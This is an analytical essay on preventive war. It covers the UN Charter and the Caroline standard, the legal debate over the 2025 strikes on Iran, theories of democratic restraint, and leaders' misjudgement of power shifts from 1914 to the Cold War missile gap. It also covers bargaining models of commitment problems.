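Article 2(4) of the UN Charter of 1945 bans the threat or use of force between states. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, Article 51 excludes both preemptive and preventive attacks, because the other side has not yet attacked in either case.

Many lawyers read it more loosely and accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. They rely on a dispute from 1837, when a British force from Canada crossed the Niagara River and burned the Caroline, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence so urgent that it left no time to deliberate. Lindley lists the conditions that lawyers draw from the case: the expected attack must be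 imminent, and the force used in response must be necessary and proportionate. The Nuremberg tribunal applied this test when it rejected Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing.

A preventive war fails the Caroline test because the threat the attacker fears may be years away. The Bush administration tried to loosen the test in its 2002 National Security Strategy, which kept the word "imminent" but dropped most of what it had required. The administration argued that terrorists and hostile states could attack without visible preparations, so the United States might have to act first even if it didn't know when or where an attack would come.

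In 2004, a High-level Panel appointed by the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, accepted self-defence against an imminent attack, but said that a state worried about a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council. The panel argued that allowing one state to act alone on such fears would mean allowing every state to do so.

| May a state use force without the Security Council's approval? | Against an imminent attack | Against a threat expected later |
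|---|---|---|
| Article 51, read literally | No | No |
| Caroline standard | Yes, if necessary and proportionate | No |
| US strategy of 2002 | Yes | Yes, if the danger is grave enough |
| High-level Panel, 2004 | Yes, if necessary and proportionate | No |

International law also depends on custom, meaning what states regularly do and accept as lawful. Lindley counted preemptive and preventive wars for this reason, though he left it to lawyers to decide whether a rate of 29 percent helps or hurts the case for a ban. States can often break a rule and still agree that it is one, so their reactions to an attack are more informative than the number of attacks. In 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Osirak. Few governments objected when Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in 2007, but Israel didn't admit to that raid for more than ten years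 and Syria denied that the building was a reactor, so neither government sought a legal judgement.

### The legal argument over Iran

In June 2025 Israel told the Security Council that it was acting against an imminent and existential threat. The United States said it had struck in collective self-defence, meaning that it was helping Israel defend itself. Russia, China and many Arab governments condemned the Israeli attack, while the G7 group of rich democracies affirmed that Israel had a right to defend itself.

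Lawyers who defended the strikes made two main arguments. One was that a threat is imminent if this is the victim's last chance to stop it. The other was that Israel and Iran had already been at war since at least 2024, when they fired missiles at each other, so Israel needed no new justification. Critics such as the international lawyer Marko Milanovic replied that nobody had shown that Iran had decided to build a bomb, let alone to use one against Israel.

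The last-chance argument would legalise most preventive wars, because a declining state attacks when it thinks its chance is running out. The argument from an existing war is narrower, but it could allow two states that have exchanged fire once to keep attacking each other whenever they like.

Both arguments were harder to make in February 2026, when Iran's known enrichment plants were already wrecked and eight months had passed since the ceasefire. The other aims that American officials gave for that war, such as regime change, are not grounds for self-defence under Article 51. The law didn't prevent the Israeli or American strikes of 2025, but it did affect how the two governments justified them, since both claimed self-defence and neither claimed a right to wage preventive war.

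### Do democracies avoid preventive war?

The Charter binds all its members equally, so it cannot explain why some are more restrained than others. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, Randall Schweller argued that democracy explains the difference. He found that leading authoritarian states in decline had preferred preventive war, but that no democracy had ever started one. Declining democracies accommodated a rising state if it was also democratic, and otherwise built up their own forces or looked for allies. Schweller did not claim that every autocracy attacks. In 1866, Napoleon III's France stood by while Prussia defeated Austria and took control of northern Germany.

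Schweller gave two main reasons, both of which depend on public opinion. The first is that voters bear the burden of a war through taxes, conscription and lost lives, and in a preventive war they do so to avoid a danger they cannot yet see. A leader who fights one can never prove that it prevented something worse, and so may get no credit for it. The second is that voters find it immoral to kill large numbers of people on a guess about the future. Silverstone points out that only the moral reason is specific to preventive war, since voters dislike the burden of any war.

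Schweller expected these restraints to keep leaders from attacking strong opponents but not weak ones. That exception makes his claim more accurate but weakens the moral half of his explanation. Attacking people for what their government might do later is no more ethical when they are weak, though the attacker usually loses less.

Democracies have also had few opportunities to break the pattern. Suppose that any declining great power, democratic or not, attacks in one case out of ten. There would still be a 35 percent chance that none of ten declining democracies attacked.

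The Rhineland crisis of 1936 shows how hard it is to tell why leaders hold back. Hitler sent troops into a part of Germany that treaties had demilitarised, and France and Britain did not respond with force. Anthony Eden, then British foreign secretary, later wrote that nobody in Britain was prepared to use force. Silverstone, whose later work Levy summarises, thinks both governments feared that a preventive war would divide their own people and leave Europe with an unstable peace that few saw as legitimate. But the historian Stephen Schuker argues that Germany was already stronger than France and Britain combined. If French and British leaders thought so too, that could explain their restraint without any moral reason.

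### Israel in 1956

*Democracy and Preventive War* (Levy and Gochal, 2001) challenged Schweller with the case of Israel, a democracy that attacked Egypt on 29 October 1956. Levy argues that fear of Egypt's new Czech arms was necessary for the attack but not sufficient.

There are competing explanations for Israel's decision to go to war in 1956. According to *Israel's way to the 1956 war*, many scholars have accepted Israeli leaders' claim that they were responding to eight years of "mini-war" along the border. *The domestic sources of Israel's decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* (2015) argues that domestic causes mattered just as much. Mass immigration had caused a severe economic crisis, and the prime minister, the ruling party's bosses and the army each saw war as a way to get what they wanted.

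Israel also had an unusually good opportunity. Britain and France had secretly agreed to join the attack because they wanted to regain control of the Suez Canal, which Egypt had nationalised in July. France had begun sending Israel tanks and aircraft, which reduced the long-term danger from Egypt's new weapons but made an early victory easier.

Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt refutes the idea that democratic institutions make preventive attacks impossible. The American diplomat George Kennan thought that the separation of powers would deny the United States the secrecy and speed that such an attack needs. Israel managed both. *A Surprise Out of Zion?* (Bass, 2015) found that the 1956 attack surprised the Eisenhower administration and that the Osirak raid surprised the Reagan administration. The 1956 case doesn't refute a claim limited to great powers, because Israel wasn't a great power and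 Egypt wasn't about to overtake one.

President Eisenhower then pressed all three attackers to withdraw, threatening Britain's currency and Israel's access to aid, and they withdrew. Legal rules can therefore make an attack more damaging to the attacker if a powerful state is willing to enforce them, even against its friends. The United States faced no risk of such pressure when it invaded Iraq.

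Levy concluded that Schweller's claim was too strong, but that democracies may well be more constrained than other states. He had argued in 2008 that American leaders used popular fears of an Iraqi bomb as a main public argument for war in 1991, and even more so in 2003. If those leaders had thought the public rejected preventive war, they would have had good reason to hide that motive.

### Was there an American norm against preventive war?

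*Preventive War and American Democracy* (Silverstone 2007) argues that for several decades after the Second World War, American politicians and citizens shared a belief that starting a war without provocation was wrong. In Silverstone's view, this norm decisively shaped how the United States dealt with growing Soviet and Chinese power. By the early 1990s it had disappeared from official thinking, and it played no part when the Clinton administration considered attacking North Korea. Military Strategy Magazine gives a later example. When Hillary Clinton said that as president she would use force if Iran tried to build a nuclear weapon, the threat caused almost no debate.

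Even in the early Cold War, people made moral arguments both for and against preventive war. Truman's former war secretary, Henry Stimson, said that Americans would be "tragically miscast" as conquerors. But the anti-communist writer James Burnham argued that the United States was morally obliged to attack the Soviet Union early if doing so would save lives overall.

The Cuban missile crisis is a better test of the norm than public speeches, because officials raised the moral objection in private. In October 1962 American spy planes found that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended destroying them. According to The New York Review of Books, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, called such an attack "Pearl Harbor in reverse" and said that for 175 years the United States had not been that kind of country.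 Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, had favoured an air strike and later said this argument changed his mind. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles.

The president also had practical reasons for caution. Air force officers couldn't promise to destroy every missile, and he expected the Soviet Union to retaliate, perhaps against West Berlin. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, thought the comparison with Pearl Harbor was false, partly because Kennedy had publicly warned Moscow not to put such weapons in Cuba. Robert Kennedy was inconsistent. On the first day of the crisis, he wondered aloud whether the United States could stage an incident that would justify going in.

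His objection was mainly to attacking without warning. A blockade met that objection, and the United States could still bomb Cuba if the missiles stayed. Moral reluctance probably helped to put the blockade first, which may have prevented a war. But that reluctance doesn't show that the president would have refused to attack if the blockade had failed.

Bacevich's *Tailors to the Emperor* quotes Kennedy's June 1963 promise that the United States "will never start a war". The next month, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it.

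### Trachtenberg's reply

Marc Trachtenberg, whose research on the early Cold War found preventive thinking throughout the American government, doubts that there was ever much of a norm against preventive war. *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012) describes his argument in reviewing his book *The Cold War and After*. He thinks Bush differed from earlier presidents mainly in openly embracing a preventive policy. In 1941 Franklin Roosevelt defended his undeclared naval war against Germany by saying that nobody waits for a rattlesnake to strike before crushing it. During the Cold War, according to *Think Again*, the United States routinely took preventive action in Central America, the Caribbean, Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

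Trachtenberg also gives international law a small role. Schuker, one of the reviewers, credits him with showing that the officials who drafted the UN Charter never thought Article 51 ruled out preventive war. Another reviewer, the German historian Jost Dülffer, replies that the relationship between power and law may have changed since then.

The political scientist Richard Betts, also writing in the roundtable, objects that Trachtenberg makes too little of the difference between preemption and prevention. Roosevelt's rattlesnake is a case of preemption, because a snake about to strike is an imminent threat. Dülffer adds that attacking first was a secondary option before Bush, and that it never happened against the Soviet Union. Officials discussed preventive war often enough to show that no norm made it unthinkable, but moral objections may still have affected what presidents decided.

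### What voters say about striking a nuclear programme

Historical records can't show how a government would have acted if the moral question alone had been different. In a survey experiment, researchers can change one detail of a story and keep the rest the same, but the participants are members of the public, not leaders.

For *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Tomz and Weeks surveyed about 2,000 adults in Britain and the United States in 2010. Respondents read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and would have its first bomb within six months, and said whether they favoured attacking its nuclear sites. The researchers randomly varied whether the country was a democracy, along with other details such as whether it was an ally. In Britain, about a third of respondents supported a strike if the country was not a democracy and about a fifth if it was, a difference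 of 13 percentage points. In the United States, the difference was about 11 points.

Respondents found a democracy less threatening and thought it more immoral to attack one. Their expectations about the losses from a strike, or whether it would work, explained little of the difference in their willingness to strike. This supports Schweller's view that moral judgements affect public opinion. But all the respondents were considering a preventive strike, so the experiment shows which targets they were more willing to hit, but not whether they objected to preventive strikes in general. Testing that would require varying how soon the country was likely to attack.

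Mark Bell and Kai Quek (2018), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, ran a similar experiment in China and found that people there were also less willing to attack a democracy than a non-democracy. The reluctance therefore can't come only from living in a democracy. Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found that people who are told a country is a democracy also make assumptions about its region, wealth and other features. Some of the effect may come from those assumptions.

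The experiments also measure opinion before any leader has tried to change it. A government that wants a war can describe its target as dangerous and undemocratic, and that would have been easy in most of the cases since 1945 that are discussed as preventive wars.

### Telling a principle from an excuse

A moral objection is most convincing as a cause of restraint if leaders expected an attack to succeed with little loss and still refused. Neither Truman in 1950 nor Kennedy in 1962 expected that. An objection is also unlikely to be an excuse if officials raise it before they see the military estimates and stick to it when the estimates improve. NSC 68 contains both the moral objection and the judgement that an attack would not work, so we can't tell from it which mattered more.

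Records of who changed their mind are more useful. Dillon's account suggests that Robert Kennedy's argument changed at least one vote, although people recalling a crisis may prefer to remember being persuaded by principle.

A norm could also work earlier, by keeping a government from acquiring the means to attack. Silverstone notes that Truman put much effort into plans for international control of nuclear weapons and never ordered a crash programme to build the forces for a preventive war. If moral reluctance was the reason, the norm partly caused American weakness in the late 1940s, so that weakness is not a separate explanation for restraint. But Truman also expected the United States to stay well ahead for years, which gave him little reason to hurry.

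Iraq is a clearer test of whether norms restrain leaders, because many Americans expected an easy victory and so had less practical reason for caution. Silverstone found that in the congressional debate of October 2002, opponents' most common reason for voting no was that attacking without an imminent threat was wrong. Nearly all who gave this reason were liberals, so some may also have been voting against a Republican president. Even if they were all sincere, they were too few to block the authorisation, which passed with 77 percent of the Senate and 69 percent of the House.

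## How well do leaders judge which way power is moving?

Leaders act on the power they expect a rival to have. Bargaining models usually assume that these expectations are correct, but in practice leaders have to guess. Many members of Congress who voted for war with Iraq in 2002, for example, believed Iraq was rebuilding weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. A wrong guess can start a war that better information would have prevented, or keep the peace when the theory predicts war.

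Leaders can be wrong about the present balance of power, which way and how fast it is shifting, or what a stronger rival would do. If they overrate their own army, they expect to win easily now. If they overrate the rival's growth, expect it too soon, or wrongly assume the rival will turn hostile, waiting looks more dangerous than it is. The opposite mistakes usually favour peace, at least for a time, because leaders who don't notice a decline won't fight over it. Mistakes can offset each other. A government that overrates both a rival's present forces and its growth will fear the future more but expect a harder war today.

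### Why doubt usually favours delay

Suppose a state is deciding whether to fight over a prize worth 100. It has a 70 percent chance of winning now and would lose 30 in the fighting, so attacking is worth 40 on average. If it never fights, it will end up with 20 if the rival is rising and 60 if the rival's growth stalls. A state that had to decide once and for all should attack if it thought the rival was more likely to rise than to stall.

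But a state can usually wait a year and look again. If its chance of winning falls only to 67 percent in that time, an attack next year is still worth 37. The state loses little by waiting and may learn that no war is needed, so it should attack at once only if it is more than about 87 percent sure of the rise. If its chance of winning would instead fall to 50 percent, an attack next year would be worth no more than giving way, and the threshold would drop back to 50 percent.

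Doubt about the trend is therefore a good reason to wait, unless the feared change is sudden. Waiting is less useful if the rival can hide its arming, because the state may then learn little from the delay. Leaders who are already certain that their chance to act is passing see no value in reassessing the trend, and they regard each year of delay as a pure loss.

### Germany's forecast of Russian strength

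Moltke, the German chief of staff, was in that state of mind by 1914. In *The Perception of Power*, Wohlforth (1987) studied how European governments judged Russia before the war. *Germany's View of Russia on the Eve of War* (Roads to the Great War, 2021) reprints his account of the German view. During the Balkan crisis of 1912, the embassy in St Petersburg, the chancellor, the war minister, the general staff and the kaiser all thought Russia too weak to act. In October 1913 the kaiser told the Austrian foreign minister that Russia would not worry him for another six years. He had heard that the tsar thought war impossible before then.

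Seven months later, Moltke told the foreign secretary that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, and that Germany should fight while it was still more or less a match for its enemies. This implied that Germany was safe only until 1916 or 1917, whereas the kaiser's remark had implied about 1919. Russia had begun a four-year rearmament programme in the meantime, and its finances and economy looked strong. Even so, that two such powerful men disagreed by two or three years suggests that nobody in Berlin could say precisely when the danger would begin.

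Tessman, Peltier and Higgins, in *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior*, offer a psychological explanation for such abrupt changes. In experiments, people stick to their first estimate and adjust it too little when new facts arrive. The paper argues that leaders do the same with a rival's power until a war or another severe crisis forces them to make a new estimate. German officials had stressed Russia's strength in internal reports until Japan defeated it in 1905, and then became uniformly dismissive. The researchers adjusted the standard figures on national power to allow for this habit, and found that the adjusted figures matched German diplomatic documents from 1871 to 1914 better than the raw ones. They tested only one country. But if they are right, a slow recovery can frighten a rival as much as a fast one, because the rival's leaders notice it late and all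 at once.

Moltke's date had some basis. Wohlforth cites the Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, who later said that even with French help Russia would have been inferior to Germany and Austria until 1917 or perhaps 1918. But Russia's performance in the war suggests that its enemies had underrated its army as it stood in 1914. The Austrian general Moritz von Auffenberg had thought that his country had a fair chance against Russia even without Germany. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, the Russian army fought really badly at only a few moments. Russia lost entire armies at Tannenberg in 1914 and Gorlice-Tarnów in 1915, but it also took eastern Galicia from Austria and occupied eastern Anatolia.

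The evidence on railways and the economy is harder to interpret. Russia's railways delivered two armies to the border of East Prussia within about two weeks of the outbreak of war, sooner than German planners had expected. By the winter of 1916–17 the railways could not keep the cities fed, and in March 1917 the monarchy fell. Russia was collapsing in the year by which Moltke had expected it to be too strong for Germany. But the war did much to cause the collapse, and with three more years of peace Russia would probably have had a larger army and economy, so the collapse doesn't refute his forecast. German leaders knew that Russia might have a revolution, since the kaiser had mentioned it in 1913, but Moltke's reasoning didn't account for it. He had good evidence that Russia was growing, but much less evidence that it would attack once it had grown.

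Wohlforth also showed that perceptions could differ sharply from the index that most statistical studies use. One study based on the index found the great powers still in balance in 1905, with Russia and its partners pulling ahead by 1910. People at the time believed nearly the reverse, that the balance was most disturbed in 1905, after Russia's defeat, and was only beginning to recover by 1910. The index gave Russia 18 percent of the great powers' strength before the First World War. Wohlforth thought it would be closer to what leaders believed to give Russia 10 percent and Germany the difference. With those figures, power in 1914 no longer looks unusually evenly spread. This change considerably weakens the finding that war was associated with even distributions of power in the twentieth century, because that finding rests on only a few very large wars.

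### Britain and France wait for a better balance

British leaders in the 1930s also expected a war with a growing rival, but they thought waiting would strengthen their position. In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue that these leaders understood the Nazi menace and did not expect appeasement to prevent an eventual war. They believed that the balance of power had already shifted in Germany's favour by the Rhineland crisis of 1936, and that British rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade. France faced the German army directly but was unwilling to act without Britain. A government that expects its odds to improve should delay a war even if it is sure the war will come. Bismarck's advice that no government should let its enemy choose the moment of an inevitable war assumes that the odds are getting worse.

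British leaders may have had less foresight than this argument implies. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, promised "peace for our time" after the Munich agreement of 1938, which is hard to reconcile with a firm expectation of war. In Powell's account, British leaders became surer of Hitler's aims only after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, which suggests that many of them still had some hope until then. They had reason to choose the same policy whether they were buying time or hoping for peace, so we can't tell from the policy which motive mattered more.

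Levy notes the common argument that Britain and France would have done better to fight in 1936 than to wait three years while Germany rearmed. The military balance in 1939 gives this argument some support. By Kugler and Domke's figures, Germany was then almost twice as strong as Britain and France combined, so the balance had not shifted in Britain's favour as its leaders had counted on. Germany had also gained Austria and the Czech arms factories. But by 1940 Britain had many more modern fighters and a more complete chain of radar stations than at the time of Munich, and it needed both to survive.

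British leaders may have been right that power was shifting in their favour but wrong about how long Hitler would wait. In Copeland's account, German leaders also expected their neighbours to catch up, which is one reason they went to war when they did. If so, roughly the same forecast led Britain to wait and Germany to attack. Rearmament can put the threatening state into relative decline, so the more successful Britain's recovery looked, the more reason Hitler had to attack soon.

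British leaders badly overrated the German air force, which in 1938 could not have bombed London on the scale they feared. A better estimate of the military balance at the time would have made an early war look less dangerous. They could also have seen that rearming was not the only way to improve their odds. In *Pity of Peace*, the historian Niall Ferguson thinks their policy was worse than the one followed before 1914 by the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, who had at least committed Britain to a coalition with a reasonable chance of defeating Germany. Ferguson's criticism of how Britain used the time is strong, but it doesn't show that Britain should have attacked in 1936.

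### The bomber gap and the missile gap

American forecasts of Soviet strength in the 1950s are a clearer test, because they can be checked against later intelligence. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), analysts predicted in 1955 that the Soviet Union would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960. It never built such a fleet. The analysts assumed that Soviet leaders would want the same weapons as American leaders did, even though the Soviet Union had little experience with long-range bombing.

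The next alarm concerned intercontinental missiles. In February 1959, the CIA (1959) expected the Soviet Union to have 500 of them ready, probably in 1962 and possibly in 1961. In the table below, the forecasts made in 1960 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The two later figures come from documents published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, including *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

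| Estimate | Soviet missiles on launchers in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| US Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, earlier in 1961 | 50–100 | |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | |

The CIA's earlier figure was at least six times the September estimate, and the Air Force's was at least eight times. The Air Force ran the American bombers and long-range land missiles, so it had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat. But even the Army and Navy had overestimated by at least a factor of two.

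The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* records that in 1960 analysts had not positively identified a single operational Soviet missile launch site and had no direct evidence of the rate of production. They assumed that Soviet leaders had been deploying their first missiles at a fairly steady pace, so their estimate of the number of missiles was largely a guess about Soviet intentions.

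Overrating Soviet growth should have strengthened the case for preventive war, since it made the American lead look more temporary than it was. Another estimate, in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, warned that 1961 would be the Soviet Union's "most favorable opportunity" to gain a decided advantage. But the same forecasts implied that the Soviet Union would soon be able to hit back hard, and the United States could respond by building more missiles. President Eisenhower was also less alarmed than his critics. Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* credits him and two of his defence secretaries with a better understanding of the nuclear balance, and blames election politics for exaggerating the danger. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. As president, he received the corrected estimate in September 1961, weeks after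 the Berlin Wall went up. It meant that the American lead was much larger than officials had thought, but he did not attack.

Later in the 1960s, analysts made the opposite mistake. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that their projections underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake American missiles. By then satellites could photograph the missiles already in place, but analysts still had to estimate how many more Soviet leaders would decide to build.

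### Why leaders read the same trend differently

In *Why Leaders Choose War*, Renshon (2006) argues that preventive action is best understood by studying the leader who decides on it. His five cases are the Suez crisis, Israel's raid on Osirak, American thinking after 1945, the standoff between India and Pakistan, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They include restraint as well as attacks, which is useful because a trait shared by leaders who attacked does little to explain why they attacked if leaders who held back had it too.

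Renshon and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman also argued that common biases favour hawks. One of these, according to Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, leads people to exaggerate an adversary's evil intentions. Another is overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which studied about 2,000 national security officials, notes that many scholars see overconfidence as a source of instability, because leaders who overrate their chances are more likely to start disastrous wars. But if nearly everyone has these biases, they can't explain why most leaders facing decline don't attack. Overconfidence can also favour waiting, for example when a government is too sure that its rearmament will succeed.

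Rachel Whitlark looks instead at what leaders believed before they took office. Volpe (2018), in *Article Review 91*, describes her comparison of two presidents facing China's first bomb. Kennedy had long thought that the spread of nuclear weapons would be catastrophic, and he doubted that anyone could deter a nuclear-armed Mao. He asked for studies of military options. Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded him in November 1963, had more faith in deterrence and let the test go ahead. Both men expected China to get the bomb, so they agreed about the trend but disagreed about how dangerous China would be afterwards.

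In Whitlark's theory, leaders leave force off the agenda only if they are relaxed about the spread of nuclear weapons in general and think the particular rival can be deterred. In *All Options on the Table*, Whitlark (2021) extends the argument to later American presidents and to Israeli prime ministers, and finds that their beliefs mattered more than the institutions around them. Trachtenberg had already reached a similar view, that people start to think about preventive war only after making a political judgement about whether they can manage the conflict.

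Volpe finds the comparison persuasive but not conclusive. Johnson inherited the studies Kennedy had ordered, so he didn't need new ones, and he may have thought it was too late to stop the test. A committee he set up after the test also considered force and sabotage. Volpe's more damaging objection is that few American officials have ever been relaxed about the spread of nuclear weapons, so a relaxed attitude can't easily explain why attacks on nuclear programmes are so rare. Under George H. W. Bush, senior officials refused even to discuss using force against North Korea because they feared that talk of it would endanger their diplomacy. Several of them, including Dick Cheney and Paul Wolfowitz, were among the most pessimistic in Washington about nuclear proliferation.

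## Why does the commitment-problem model seem to predict more war than occurs?

The basic bargaining model assumes both states know in advance how far the rising state's power will jump, and it predicts war whenever the jump is large enough. Real leaders have to guess, and their uncertainty usually favours waiting. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models this by having states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. It finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. Relaxing the model's other assumptions also changes the prediction, but doesn't always make war less likely.

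### When arming is a choice

The basic model treats a power shift as something that neither state can control. Economic growth fits this description to some extent. But in *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, such as a nuclear weapons programme. A government can decide against such an investment, and it has good reason to if the likely result is an attack.

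Suppose a strong state, A, and a weaker one, B, share benefits worth 100 over the long run. A now gets 80 and B gets 20. B is considering two weapons. The small one costs 2 and would raise B's share to 25, while the large one costs 5 and would raise it to 50. If A attacks before the weapon is ready, the war destroys a quarter of the benefits and leaves A with 70 and B with 5. As in the basic model, B can't commit to taking less than its new strength allows.

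| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| B builds nothing | 80 | 20 |
| B builds the small weapon and A accepts it | 75 | 23 |
| B builds the large weapon and A accepts it | 50 | 45 |
| A attacks while B is building the large weapon | 70 | 0 |

If A can see what B is doing, there is no war. B builds the small weapon, which A would rather accept than fight over, and doesn't try to build the large one, which A would fight to prevent. The threat of preventive war has limited what B builds without A carrying it out, so its effect doesn't show up in a count of wars.

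Now suppose B can hide the large programme and A attacks only if it finds proof. If A has a better than 56 percent chance of finding the programme in time, B still won't risk building it. If A's chance is lower, B does better by building, so A can't rely on finding proof. A then gains by attacking without proof once it thinks B is more than one-third likely to be building. This can lead A to attack when B is building nothing but can't prove it. A failed search doesn't reassure A much, because a search could also fail if the programme were well hidden.

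Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, apply this reasoning to the 2003 invasion. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, American leaders had less faith that their intelligence agencies would spot a threat in time, and they feared that Iraq might give a bomb to terrorists. They also expected an easy victory, as in 1991. The United States did not invade North Korea, which had an active nuclear programme when Iraq had none, because North Korea's conventional forces could do heavy damage to the United States and its allies. A North Korean bomb would also change less, because the United States had few options there anyway.

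The argument fits Iraq better than 1914. German leaders knew roughly when Russia's military programme would finish, so by this logic either the threat of a German attack should have stopped Russia from starting the programme, or Germany should have tolerated it. Perhaps Russian leaders doubted that Germany would fight. Much of Russia's growth was also economic, and Debs and Monteiro's result doesn't cover growth that a government can't simply stop.

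Another difficulty is that the model depends on leaders' own estimates of what a war would cost and achieve. In 2013 Debs and Monteiro judged that a preventive war against Iran would cost too much for what it could achieve. They were giving advice, not a forecast, but the United States and Israel have since attacked Iran twice. An analyst who estimates the costs after the event can make the model fit either war or peace.

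### Bargaining over power itself

In the basic model, the rising state can offer money or territory but can't offer to have a smaller army. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) lets the two states negotiate over their military capabilities as well. If both have full information and what they trade affects only their chances in a war, they never fight, however large or fast the power shift would have been.

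In the first case of the earlier worked example, the rising state could have prevented the war by conceding the first period's prize and giving up enough weapons to keep its rival's chance of winning above about 53 percent. Giving up some of its future strength would have been in its interest, because the state would have averaged 0.60 of the prize per period, compared with 0.20 from a war.

Scrapping a battleship is more convincing than promising not to use it, because a replacement takes years to build. Before the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the American fleet was growing so fast that Britain expected to fall behind. In the treaty, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies, and 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones were scrapped. In 1951 France and Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. This let Germany's economy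 grow while giving France early warning if Germany began to rearm.

States can also limit their own arms without negotiating. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul limited the rebuilding of his navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's, to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Chadefaux thinks many such bargains leave no trace, because a government that expects a larger fleet to provoke an attack never builds it. This could explain why so few dangerous power shifts appear in the record. But the lack of a large navy isn't by itself evidence of a bargain, since most countries without one never wanted it. Researchers also need records of why a government held back, as they have for Choiseul.

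Chadefaux also explains why such bargains can fail. Some sources of power are valuable in themselves. China, for example, might refuse to slow its economic growth to reassure its neighbours. When states bargain over something that brings both wealth and strength, they may fight if the rising state is less patient than the declining one. The declining state then wants a large concession now to protect its future, but the rising state cares too much about the present to make it.

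Other capabilities can't be divided. A state can't acquire half of its first nuclear weapon, so it may have to choose between a concession that leaves it exposed and one that doesn't satisfy its rival. Disarming to reassure one rival also weakens a state against all the others. Before 1914, Russia couldn't have cut its army to calm Germany without also weakening itself against Austria-Hungary.

Domestic politics can also undo a bargain, because a declining state has to trust both the other side's current government and its successors. In 1930 Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, signed a follow-up to the Washington treaty. Many right-wing politicians and army officers considered this treason, and a gunman shot him that year. In 1934 a later Japanese government gave notice that it would leave the treaty system.

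A first nuclear weapon is more likely than economic growth to cause a preventive war, because it shifts power suddenly and is hard to divide. Growth is also hard to bargain away, but it is usually slow. Consistent with this, most preventive wars and strikes since 1981 were aimed at suspected weapons programmes.

### When leaders and their countries want different things

The basic model treats each state as a single person who bears all the losses of a war and enjoys all the gains. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, instead give the decision to a leader whose share of the gains may differ from their share of the losses. They call the ratio of the first share to the second the leader's political bias. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs a war as the whole country would. A general who would win glory and power has a bias above 1, and a politician who would lose office after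 a defeat may have a bias below 1.

In one of their examples, two countries are equally rich. War costs each a tenth of its wealth, and the loser also gives up 40 percent of its wealth to the winner. Their formula then gives the chance of winning that a leader needs before war looks worthwhile:

| Leader's bias | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 42% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 83% |

Their model doesn't include a shift in power, but it helps explain why leaders may be reluctant to start a preventive war. An elected leader who would face the losses from war immediately, but could leave the dangers of waiting to a successor, has a bias below 1.

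A short time in office has a similar effect. In the first case of the worked example, the declining state attacked because it gave the next period 0.9 times as much weight as the present one. Suppose its leader cares only about their own time in office and has a 70 percent chance of still holding it in the next period. The weight then falls to 0.63. Below about 0.67, getting the whole prize now is worth more than fighting, so this leader would accept a deal that a leader who also cared about the country's later future would refuse.

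Bias can also cause wars. Jackson and Morelli show that a country may gain by choosing a leader who is biased towards war, because its rival will pay more to avoid a fight. If both countries do this, there may be no payment that satisfies both leaders, and they fight. Even two unbiased leaders may go to war if neither can trust the other to keep the peace after receiving a payment. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends their model to leaders who stay in power for a long time. It finds that war sometimes comes only after a substantial delay, so a decade of peace doesn't prove that a hostile leader has accepted the situation.

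Treating leaders separately from their countries lowers the predicted number of preventive wars only if most leaders lose more from such wars than they gain. That is plausible for elected leaders, who face the losses before the gains, but less so for rulers who expect to be in power for decades, or who think that national decline will bring down their regime, as some did in Vienna before 1914. Jackson and Morelli didn't measure any real leader's bias, so the overall effect is unknown.

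### Lake's case against a purely rational account of Iraq

Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, also used the Iraq War to examine the model, but he was less satisfied with it than Debs and Monteiro were. He agreed that the commitment problem was real, since Iraq could not credibly promise to stay disarmed. But he thought two things outside the theory made the problem impossible to solve: the Bush administration already believed that Saddam Hussein was uniquely evil, and Saddam could not send accurate signals to several audiences at once. Admitting that he had no weapons of mass destruction might have helped him with Washington, but it would have made him look weak to Iran and to his enemies at home.

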